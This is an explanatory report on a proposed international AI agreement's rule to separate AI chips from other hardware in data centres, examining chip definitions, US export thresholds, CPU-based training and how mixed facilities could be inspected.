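# Separating AI chips from other hardware in data centres, and verifying facilities that mix them

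## The proposed separation rule and what inspectors need to know

Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would send inspectors into data centres, the buildings where companies and governments run thousands of computers. The inspectors would find out how many AI chips each building holds and what those chips are doing. Many data centres also hold ordinary computers that aren't used for AI. Should states have to keep the AI chips separate from these computers, so that inspectors can check the chips more easily?

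Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, included such a rule in a draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit AI training, possibly for decades. The aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before it is safe. The researchers concede in their notes that the separation rule might cause more trouble than it saves. The draft remains a proposal, and no inspectorate of this kind exists.

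### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another example. These chips do a narrow range of arithmetic very fast, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. A general-purpose chip, such as the central processing unit (CPU) in a standard server, can run almost any program but does these multiplications far more slowly.

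AI chips need other hardware to work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the equipment is arranged: the chip sits on a circuit board with memory, several boards share an enclosed server with supporting chips, and racks of servers and support equipment make up a cluster. The supporting equipment includes host processors (the CPUs that start, feed and coordinate the AI chips), storage and network switches. A separation rule would leave this ancillary hardware in place. The rule concerns mixed facilities, where AI chips share the building with unrelated hardware, such as a bank's payment servers.

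Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who has found a chip still has to check what it is being used for.

The size of a training run is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Scher and colleagues use it as their unit of comparison, so a set of chips with the combined speed of 16 H100s counts as 16 H100-equivalents.

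Their draft would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. For further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, because training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

How quickly a cluster reaches these limits depends on its size. Sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would pass 10^22 in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Scher and colleagues made the same calculation for other sizes and attached a target date for registering each:

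| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

### The text of Article V

Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, qualify.

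Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Training on 16 unmonitored chips would take two years to reach the prohibited scale. A lower threshold would cover more clusters, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect even a 16-chip threshold to be difficult to enforce, though they say it might still have to drop to 8.

Under Article V, each state must bring all its covered clusters into facilities that it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the inspections, within 120 days of the agreement entering into force. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and interconnections. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. The 120-day deadline is hard to reconcile with the timetable in the draft's appendix, where work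 on clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents continues into the second year.

The article covers separation in one sentence. In the declared facilities, states "aim to avoid co-locating AI chips with non-ancillary non-AI computer hardware". This wording is weaker than that of nearby provisions. States "must" consolidate their chips further if the Technical Body requests it, but a state that honestly tried to separate its chips and still left them in mixed buildings would probably not be in breach. The sentence doesn't set a deadline or specify how much other hardware is too much. Scher and colleagues don't define "ancillary", and they acknowledge that no clear line divides AI chips from other chips.

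"Co-location" here means housing two kinds of hardware in one building. The data-centre trade uses almost the same word, "colocation", for renting space, power and cooling in someone else's data centre and installing your own machines there. Either can occur without the other. A colocation site could hold only AI chips, belonging to ten different tenants, and a company could mix hardware in a building it owns.

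Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they propose the rule because mixing AI chips with other hardware might make it harder to verify how the AI chips are being used. They cite as a precedent a clause in the 1991 START I treaty that kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch facilities to ease monitoring. But the same notes concede that separation is "not strictly necessary, and it may not be desired", because AI chips often share buildings with other chips today, and changing that could be a greater inconvenience than monitoring the AI chips where they are. This passage appears almost word for word in a parallel version of the notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, so it is unlikely to be a slip. The case for the rule depends on how the two inconveniences compare, and neither version of the notes estimates either one.

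A year earlier, Aaron Scher had put the case more firmly in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a long catalogue of possible checks that includes an entry headed "No colocation with non-AI compute". Scher and Thiergart argue that data centres built only for AI would let inspectors apply "numerous crucial" measures without side effects on other computing. For example, a reading of the whole building's power draw would be useless if power-hungry jobs unrelated to AI were also running there. They rate the idea highly feasible, on a timescale of one to two years. But their entry is about data centres built for AI, and the estimate does not obviously apply to clearing out a mixed building that is already in use.

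Scher and Thiergart also list keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military installations, where inspectors might see secrets. Article V has no equivalent. The later draft deals with sensitive sites in Article VII instead, by allowing more automated checks there and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

### Counting, checking and switching off

Whether separation is worth anything depends on what inspectors have to do once they are inside the building.

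Inspectors have to count the AI chips in the racks and check that they match the register, and continue to match it over time. A state must therefore give 14 days' notice before it moves any AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. In an AI-only facility, the inspectors would want to see nearly every server anyway. In a mixed facility, they must also check that the servers the owner calls ordinary contain no AI chips, which means examining machines that are not on the register.

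Inspectors have to check how the chips are used. Article VII lists possible methods: resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, declarations of the jobs the chips are running, and reruns of some of those jobs to check the declarations. Mixing AI chips with other hardware affects some of these methods more than others, because measurements of a whole building include the other hardware, while reruns of declared jobs don't depend on it.

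Power readings are the weakest case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Separation would reduce this ambiguity by moving some of that other computing out of the building, but it would not remove it, since an owner can run a climate simulation on AI chips too.

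Mixing hardware also makes network traffic harder to verify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which a verifier records all the data that enters or leaves a data centre as time-stamped hashes (short codes that are computed from the data but do not reveal it). The owner must later show that the declared jobs account for that traffic. If unrelated servers use the same connection, the verifier records their traffic too, and somebody has to explain it or filter it out.

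Finally, if the Technical Body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance, Article VII requires the owner to power down the AI hardware, and inspectors or approved devices then confirm continually that it stays off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats shutdown as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring, and has inspectors from rival states confirm it. The paper also notes that shutdown would lose the economic benefits of inference. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see shutdown as the reliable fallback when every AI chip is in a controlled facility, because the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point.

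In a mixed facility, that point may also feed other people's computers. Scher and colleagues' draft also defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment, which neighbouring servers may share. Taken literally, an order to switch off the AI hardware in a mixed building could also shut down the bank's payment servers.

### Fewer sites or unmixed sites

Article V combines consolidation, which puts AI chips in fewer sites, with separation, which keeps other hardware out of those sites. Some benefits that might be credited to separation come from consolidation alone. Scher and colleagues want AI chips in a small number of known places partly to limit "breakout", a dash by one state to build superintelligence before the others can stop it. Chips in a few known buildings are easier to watch and to disable, and much of the advantage for watching, at least,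 comes from having few buildings, whatever else is inside them.

They also argue much harder for consolidation than for separation. They consider consolidation the only feasible option at present short of destroying the world's existing AI chips, because current chips aren't secure enough for trustworthy remote monitoring, though they think two to five more years of research might change that. They make no such claim for separation. MIRI's own web summary of *An International Agreement* spends one sentence on the plan to gather chips into a smaller number of declared data centres and doesn't mention separation.

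The two changes can conflict. Under the draft's appendix, data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay where they are, in private ownership, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters below 1,000 have to move into larger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A university might keep three eight-chip servers in a machine room next to its email and library systems. Consolidation would move those 24 chips to a large data centre. If that is a commercial site full of ordinary servers, inspectors would have one fewer site to visit, but the chips would be as mixed with other hardware as before.

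At a large site that is already mixed, by contrast, monitoring can start without moving anything. Separating the site requires moving out either the AI chips or everything else, which may leave the country with two buildings instead of one. Article V does not settle which should move.

### Separation in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and Scher and Thiergart's catalogue. Those two contain a separation rule, and both come from MIRI with Scher as an author. The comparison does not show whether any of the other six has one, because it has no line for separation. It does have a line for consolidating chips into monitored facilities, where only the MIRI draft is marked. But a missing mark is weak evidence that a proposal lacks the measure, since Scher and Thiergart's catalogue is unmarked even though it names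 centralising existing AI chips among the measures on which work must start early.

Koopmanschap and Barten also set out a regime that they consider technically sufficient to stop violations at monitored sites. It includes cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms, reruns of declared jobs and, as a last resort, shutdown, but it does not include separation. This is weak evidence that inspectors could manage without separation, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine mixed facilities and leave aside legal and commercial obstacles.

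Four of the eight proposals they compare set a limit on training. MIRI's is the strictest, a ban at 10^24 FLOP; the others start at 10^25 or 10^27. The proposals also differ widely on the size of cluster that triggers oversight. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would license clusters from 10^17 FLOP per second, which is about 100 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* from 10^18, about 1,000. A separation rule that used either of those thresholds would mostly affect large installations. With MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s, the rule would also cover university machine rooms, where AI chips are likely to share space with other hardware.

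## Deciding which hardware counts as AI hardware

To apply Article V, an inspector would have to sort the machines in a building into three classes: AI chips, the ancillary hardware they need, and everything else. Only hardware in the third class has to leave. The ancillary class is needed because a rule that banned all non-AI chips from the building would also remove the host processors, which are ordinary CPUs. The same model of CPU can therefore be ancillary in one rack and unrelated in the next, depending on its use.

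Scher and colleagues try to avoid distinguishing AI chips from other chips by measuring a cluster's total capacity, counting any chips that could be configured to train or run AI models. This is a sensible way to decide what to monitor, since erring on the side of caution only adds some monitoring. But it doesn't help separate AI chips from other hardware, because Article V requires a decision about each machine and capacity is a single number for a whole set of chips. The capacity test also depends on the distinction, because a covered cluster is by definition a set of AI chips, and someone has to decide which chips to count.

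The draft's definition of an AI chip covers chips designed primarily for AI, such as GPUs and TPUs, and "may also include" other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues leave the exact wording to an unwritten annex. The first category depends on what the designer intended and the second on what an owner could do, so a modern server CPU can fall into the second without belonging to the first. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use a narrower definition in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, covering only high-end data-centre chips targeted at AI. They also advise governments to exclude non-AI computing from their controls.

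Inspectors could look for physical signs. Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes on chip factories that current AI chips can be recognised by their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies data very fast. These features easily distinguish an AI chip from a phone chip, but they work less well in a server room. Intel's Xeon Max, a server CPU, has matrix circuits and 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 80 gigabytes on a standard H100 AI chip.

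### Measuring a chip's speed

The draft measures chips by their Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles this figure because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. "Non-sparse" means the figure leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied.

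An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second (990 TFLOP/s), or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's TPP. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 works twice as fast, but the bit length halves, so its TPP is still 15,840.

In the draft, 15,840 is both the TPP of one H100 and the combined speed of sixteen H100s in TFLOP/s, which is the threshold for a covered cluster. That threshold is 253,440 in TPP.

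### The American export criteria

The United States uses the same formula to decide which chips need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the main entry, 3A090. The entry requires exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, choose the bit length that gives the highest TPP, and add up all the processing units on the chip.

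The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A small chip that packs in a lot of computing can therefore need a licence when a larger chip of the same speed does not. Merging the entry's two performance categories gives these limits:

| TPP | Speed at 16 bits | Performance density that brings the chip under control |
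|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | 300 TFLOP/s or more | any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 150 to 300 TFLOP/s | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 100 to 150 TFLOP/s | 3.2 or more |
| below 1,600 | below 100 TFLOP/s | none |

These thresholds are as of February 2025. A newer rule builds on the same entry and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), has been in effect since 19 November 2026.

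The American criteria differ from the draft's definition mainly in that they cover fast chips regardless of what the chips were designed for. They include any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, about 30% of an H100's. Below that threshold, they exclude chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Scher and Thiergart adopt the American criteria for simplicity and conclude that these criteria exclude most CPUs and most GPUs not intended for data centres. The draft names GPUs without any such exception and sets no minimum speed, so a gaming card or a ten-year-old accelerator would count towards a cluster's total.

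Under the marketing test, gaming cards may fall outside the American definition because of how their maker sold them, even when an owner has filled a data-centre rack with them. An inspector who can see the rack can tell that the cards are in a data centre without knowing how they were marketed.

The American rules also contain a threshold for whole facilities. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s, or 47 times the draft's threshold. The American threshold measures how much computing certain customers can use, so it doesn't restrict what other hardware the building may contain.

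A treaty could copy the American limits for individual chips into its annex. The limits are precise, and exporters already use them to classify chips. But the United States wrote them to restrict China, and it keeps changing the related rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule replaced a worldwide licence requirement with narrower controls and abolished several exemptions. China is unlikely to accept a definition that the United States could revise alone. Under the draft, the Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to definitions, and the United States and China could each veto them.

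The way US rules treat doubtful chips may be more useful to inspectors than the numerical thresholds. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall into the strictest category, and that their designers meant them for data centres, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Under the February 2025 text, that evidence could be a data sheet from an approved designer, or an attestation that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed these options. A separation rule could likewise count a processor as an AI chip until its owner shows that it isn't one.

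### AI work on ordinary processors

CPUs are hard to classify because manufacturers now build AI circuits into them. Intel's recent server CPUs have a matrix unit in each core (one of the independent processors that make up a CPU). Intel says each unit can perform 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. A 56-core chip running at 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles a second, therefore has a peak speed of about 115 TFLOP/s, roughly an eighth of an H100's.

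This chip's TPP is about 1,840, just above the lowest American limit. It would be controlled only if its logic circuits covered less than about 570 square millimetres, and those of Intel's 56-core chips cover roughly 1,600, so it is not controlled. Intel already sells 128-core server CPUs. A 128-core chip with the same units and clock speed as the 56-core chip would reach about 260 TFLOP/s and a TPP of about 4,200, and would be controlled unless its logic circuits covered more than 2,600 square millimetres. Server CPUs are therefore already close to the limits. Scher and Thiergart caution that their exclusion of most CPUs may not last, because other kinds of hardware may become useful for AI.

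Suppose each CPU performs roughly 100 TFLOP/s. About 160 CPUs would then reach the draft's threshold of 15,840 TFLOP/s. With two CPUs in each server, that is 80 servers, which fit in a few racks. A large data centre for ordinary cloud computing can hold thousands of servers.

Counting such CPUs as AI chips because owners can repurpose them would make a great many ordinary data centres covered clusters and leave hardly anything to separate in a mixed facility. If they don't count, a state could keep a set of processors that nominally exceeds the threshold in a building that no inspector visits. Drafters can't use peak speed to settle this, because it exaggerates what these CPUs can do.

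Peak speed is what a chip would reach if every multiplying circuit were busy in every clock cycle and never waited for data. No real training run achieves this. Scher and colleagues assume half the peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Scher and Thiergart use 40% of peak for training and 20% for inference as an illustration.

CPUs probably fall further below their peak speed in training than H100s do. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, where fast links connect the chips. The 160 CPUs are spread over 80 servers, so far more of the data they exchange has to cross the data centre's network. At half their peak speed, the CPUs would need about two weeks to reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. At a tenth of their peak, they would need 72 days to reach that threshold and about 20 years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. They would also be expensive to run, because 160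 of them draw 56 kilowatts at Intel's rating of 350 watts for a 56-core chip, compared with 11 kilowatts for sixteen H100s.

American officials already consider more than a chip's peak computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some exports to China, but only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write data. An independent laboratory must also test the chips before export, and it may test a sample from each batch. Inspectors could use the same procedure to measure a chip's performance instead of relying on advertised figures.

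Adding memory bandwidth to the definition would not separate CPUs from AI chips, however. An H100 can move about 3,350 gigabytes a second, roughly eleven times as much as Intel's 56-core chip, which can move about 300. But the H100 also does arithmetic nearly nine times as fast, so the two chips can move fairly similar amounts of data per operation. A better measure, which the draft does not include, would be the speed of an actual training job on the whole cluster, including its network.

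### A language model trained on CPUs

At least one substantial language model was trained entirely on CPUs. A group of Japanese universities and companies, with the research institute RIKEN, released Fugaku-LLM in May 2024 after training it on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe that has no GPUs. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 380 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The usual estimate for training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

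6 × 13 billion × 380 billion ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

Training on CPUs alone can exceed the draft's 10^22 threshold. Fugaku-LLM, which was trained this way, used about three times that much computing. Reaching the ban at 10^24 would take about 34 times as much as Fugaku-LLM used, and DeepSeek-V3 used about 100 times as much.

The Japanese team used 13,824 of Fugaku's processors. At Fujitsu's peak figure of 13.5 TFLOP/s each, that is about 190 H100-equivalents, twelve times the threshold for a covered cluster. The team also reported that better software made the matrix calculations about six times faster on the same processors. Their peak speed did not change, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of useful capacity.

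Fugaku-LLM shows that some CPUs can do monitored-scale training, but not every room full of servers could do the same. Fugaku has two advantages that a bank's servers lack: its processors have high-bandwidth memory, and Fujitsu designed them and their network for very large scientific calculations.

Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since they include "every supercomputer" in their examples of covered clusters. That must include Fugaku, whose CPUs add up to about 2,200 H100-equivalents, even though the definition refers to sets of AI chips. The example fits the definition only if Fugaku's CPUs are treated as repurposable hardware. But then the drafters have to explain in the annex why those CPUs count and the CPUs in a cloud data centre don't.

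Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, put CPUs and consumer GPUs out of scope and leave it to further research whether such chips could be used to violate an agreement. They expect control of monitored sites to remain effective even if the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, but partly because they have excluded general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security features. This expectation therefore doesn't extend to the ordinary servers in a mixed facility.

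Consumer GPUs raise a similar problem outside data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that if people could pool gaming cards for a distributed training run, checking those cards would be very difficult and would threaten privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice a large attempt. The danger is smaller for a separation rule, which applies only inside declared facilities. The simplest course there is to treat all GPUs in racks as AI chips, whoever the maker sold them to.

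### What "ancillary" could mean

After identifying the AI chips, inspectors have to decide which other machines may stay. The draft's definition of "AI hardware" doesn't mention host processors or storage. Host processors are the easy case, because the two CPUs in a standard server with eight H100s add only about 2.5% to its computing capacity, even at 100 TFLOP/s each.

Some products are easy to classify because they combine both kinds of processor. AMD's MI300A puts CPU cores and a GPU in a single package, so no owner could move the CPU cores to another building. It clearly counts as an AI chip under the American method, which adds up all the processing units on a chip. But AMD also sells it for scientific work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses tens of thousands of these packages in El Capitan, a supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons. A separation rule would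 let El Capitan's processors stay with AI chips because of their design, even though they are mainly used for work unrelated to AI.

Storage is harder to classify. Training needs racks of drives for the data and saved copies of the model, but these racks do no AI calculations, and the same storage system can also hold a bank's records.

Servers that run tools for AI agents are even harder to classify, because nothing about the machines distinguishes them from web servers. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as writing and running a program. The model runs on AI chips, but the program usually runs on an ordinary CPU server. Developers also use such servers for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides changes to its parameters. The CPU servers run the attempts and often compute the scores.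 Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, so under that definition these servers take part in training even though they don't change the model's parameters.

An annex could define "ancillary" by one of three connections to the AI chips: being in the same server, on the same network, or working on the same job. The choice makes a large difference:

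| Hardware | Same server | Same network | Same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processors | stays | stays | stays |
| Racks of storage for training data | leaves | stays | stays |
| CPU servers running agents' tools | leaves | stays | stays while it does this work |
| Storage shared with a bank | leaves | stays | unclear |
| Bank's payment servers, shared network | leaves | stays | leaves |
| Bank's payment servers, own network | leaves | leaves | leaves |

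The same-server test is the easiest to check, since an inspector only has to open the enclosure. But it is too strict for practical use, because training data would have to come from another building and developers would have to run their agents' programs away from the models. It also encourages owners to put one cheap AI chip in each ordinary server so that the whole server counts as ancillary. To detect this, inspectors would need a required minimum share of AI computing per server.

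A network test has the opposite weakness, because it would count almost everything on a shared network as AI hardware, including the bank's servers. The draft's threshold for a cluster is links above 25 gigabits a second, and links that fast are common between ordinary servers.

The November 2026 export rule sets a more demanding test for when data centres are linked. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), they count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. But that rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so a broad reading of "linked" makes it stricter, whereas a broad reading in a separation rule weakens it by letting more hardware stay. A treaty that used one definition for both purposes would therefore be strict about one and lax about the other.

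The same-job test comes closest to the purpose of the rule because it classifies hardware by whether it serves the AI chips. But a cloud company can use a CPU server for an AI agent at noon and for a customer's payroll an hour later, so inspectors would need records of what the CPU servers do. That means monitoring machines that separation was supposed to let them ignore. Requiring a server to work only for the AI chips would make the test easier to check, but the company would lose the savings it gets from sharing servers among customers.

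A workable definition would probably combine the tests. Anything in the same server as an AI chip could stay, subject to the minimum share. Other equipment could stay if the owner listed it in the register, connected it to a network that serves only the AI chips, and used it for nothing else. Power and cooling equipment that also serves the neighbours would need separate treatment.

The definition would also need to limit the quantity of ancillary hardware. A developer that trains agents might reasonably ask to keep 1,000 CPUs for running the agents' tools. At 100 TFLOP/s each, those CPUs have a combined peak of about 100 H100-equivalents, six times the threshold for a covered cluster. Without a limit, they would all be ancillary and the building would count as an AI-only facility, but the inspectors would still have to check that nobody was training a model on the CPUs.

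## How AI chips and other hardware are housed today

Scher and colleagues say that AI chips "often" share sites with other chips, but don't give a count. Any count would depend on how sharing is defined. Almost every AI chip shares a server with a CPU, and Article V would not restrict that. At the other extreme, a cloud company can run AI chips and email servers in the same region, an area where it has several data centres, without mixing them in any one building. A separation rule matters between these extremes, at the level of the hall (a large room full of racks), the building or the campus.

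### Inside the server and the rack

*CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026), a survey of server processors for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists how many CPUs current AI servers contain. Nvidia puts one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs on one module. AMD and Amazon pair one CPU with four AI chips, and Google puts two CPUs in a server with eight TPUs.

AI chips need other hardware, such as memory, network links and switches, which uses a large share of the electricity even in an AI-only facility. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* assumes that the computing equipment as a whole draws 1.74 times as much power as the AI chips alone, based on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. On Epoch's figures, the AI chips use about 57% of the computing equipment's power,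 the rest of their servers about 30%, and equipment outside the servers, such as switches, about 12%.

### Buildings designed for AI

Heat is the main reason to give AI chips their own halls. Forkast's *Data Centers*, an online explainer, puts an ordinary rack at 5 to 15 kilowatts. A GB200 rack can draw about 140 kilowatts, as much as 9 to 28 ordinary racks. Air can't carry that much heat away from such a small space, so operators pipe cold liquid directly into the servers. Designing a building around those pipes is easier than adding them later.

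Cable length also affects how AI chips are housed. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design called Fairwater, in which every GPU can communicate with every other GPU. Longer cables add delay, so Microsoft stacks the racks on two floors to keep them closer together. A row of payment servers in the middle of such a hall would push the GPUs further apart.

The first Fairwater campus, in Wisconsin, separates its hardware by building. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), the GPUs work as a single cluster, and a separate data centre on the site stores and processes their data. Wong and Patel estimate that a Fairwater CPU and storage building draws 48 megawatts and the main GPU cluster 295 megawatts, which puts the CPU and storage building at about 14% of the combined total. Microsoft itself says that traditional air-cooled servers make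 up about 10% of capacity.

Fairwater is good evidence that a company will separate AI chips from most other hardware for engineering reasons, without a treaty. But Microsoft built the second data centre to serve the first, so Fairwater is weak evidence about whether companies would separate AI chips from unrelated hardware. Inspectors would also be interested in the second data centre itself. Wong and Patel say it needs tens of thousands of CPUs, and if those have matrix units, their combined peak speed is far above the draft's threshold for a covered cluster.

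### Why developers want CPUs nearby

In reinforcement learning, however, the GPUs may have to wait while CPU servers run and score a model's attempts. Wong and Patel argue that developers therefore need large groups of CPUs close to the GPUs, especially for training in programming and mathematics, where the CPUs compile code and check answers. Agents add to the demand for CPUs after training, because they use tools, databases and websites far more often than a person would.

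Wong and Patel report that by February 2026, leading AI developers were running out of CPUs for reinforcement learning and competing with cloud companies for ordinary servers. Intel had unexpectedly depleted its stock and was looking to raise prices. Wong and Patel also expect the CPU share to grow, because AI chips are improving faster than CPUs in work done per watt. If a new generation of GPUs did twice as much work with the same electricity while CPUs stayed the same, the 295-megawatt cluster would need 96 megawatts of CPUs and storage to keep up, raising the ratio from one in six to one in three.

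Large cloud contracts now mention CPUs as well as GPUs. OpenAI's $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced in November 2025, gives it hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs and the option to expand to tens of millions of CPUs for agents. The CPU figure probably refers to processor cores or rented shares of a processor. Wong and Patel say Intel shipped just over 100 million of its main server CPUs in the five years to November 2022. At that rate, 20 million whole chips would be about a year of Intel's output. Twenty million cores would fit on about 156,000 of Intel's 128-core chips, which is still a lot of hardware to classify as ancillary or unrelated.

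Cooling and cable length favour putting GPUs in a separate hall or building, which can still be close enough to the CPUs that support them. At Fairwater, the CPUs are in a building next door. Some of the supporting hardware may be much further away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network that joins GPUs, storage and millions of CPU cores across several sites, so an inspector in Wisconsin could find that some of the CPUs supporting the local GPUs are in Georgia.

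A rule that allowed a support building on the same campus would suit the Fairwater design, but one that required moving the CPUs off campus would conflict with how developers now train agents.

### AI chips in ordinary data centres

Companies also install AI chips in buildings they designed for other work. Microsoft says it uses liquid cooling for AI in "many" of its existing data centres, by adding heat-exchanger units. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, describes a traditional data centre as running millions of separate applications for many customers. These statements make it very likely that some Microsoft buildings are mixed, but they don't show how many, or whether the AI racks share halls with the other servers.

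It is also hard to tell from satellite images which hardware is inside Amazon's data centres. Epoch notes that a standard AWS data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as AI racks draw more power, so today's mixture may partly reflect an older generation of chips.

Mixing could increase as cloud companies retire millions of servers they bought during the pandemic. Wong and Patel report that the newest CPUs can do the same work with less than a fifth of the electricity, which leaves more power for GPUs. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts a traditional data centre at 10 to 25 megawatts. Replacing 20 megawatts of old servers in such a building would free at least 16 megawatts. That could supply about 114 GB200 racks with some 8,200 GPUs, if the owner could cool them.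 Four-fifths of the building's power would then go to AI, while the new CPUs did all the old work.

Replacing old servers to free up power for GPUs is attractive in the many places where power is scarce. An owner who can't get a larger grid connection for a new AI building may still be able to do this in an existing one. It is unclear how often owners then put the GPUs in the same building, since they could also use the freed power elsewhere on a campus.

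Other hardware can share a site with AI chips for different reasons:

- **Scientific computing.** Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has 1,792 servers with four Nvidia A100 GPUs each and 3,072 servers with only CPUs. The GPUs add up to about 2,260 H100-equivalents. The two groups have separate cabinets but use the same high-speed network and file storage. Scientists use both for simulations and data analysis as well as AI.
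- **Cryptocurrency mining.** An online list, *Every data center we’re tracking*, describes TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York as a mixture of AI computing and cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines draw a lot of power continuously, so they would confuse a power reading more than most office servers would.

### Mixed campuses and cloud regions

The evidence is better for whole campuses than for individual buildings, but campus figures can make AI chips look more mixed with other hardware than they are. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Google runs both AI and ordinary cloud work at its groups of sites around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. It cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the Columbus sites have more than 1 gigawatt of capacity, of which about 500 megawatts, or roughly half, is for AI. But the estimate combines several campuses, and the split could be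 the same if Google put AI in half the buildings and cloud computing in the other half.

One of those Columbus-area sites shows how much the choice of boundary matters. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* estimates that the site has 333 megawatts of computing power and 324,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch calls it an AI data centre, but under Epoch's definition such a site only has to run specialised AI hardware and can also contain other hardware.

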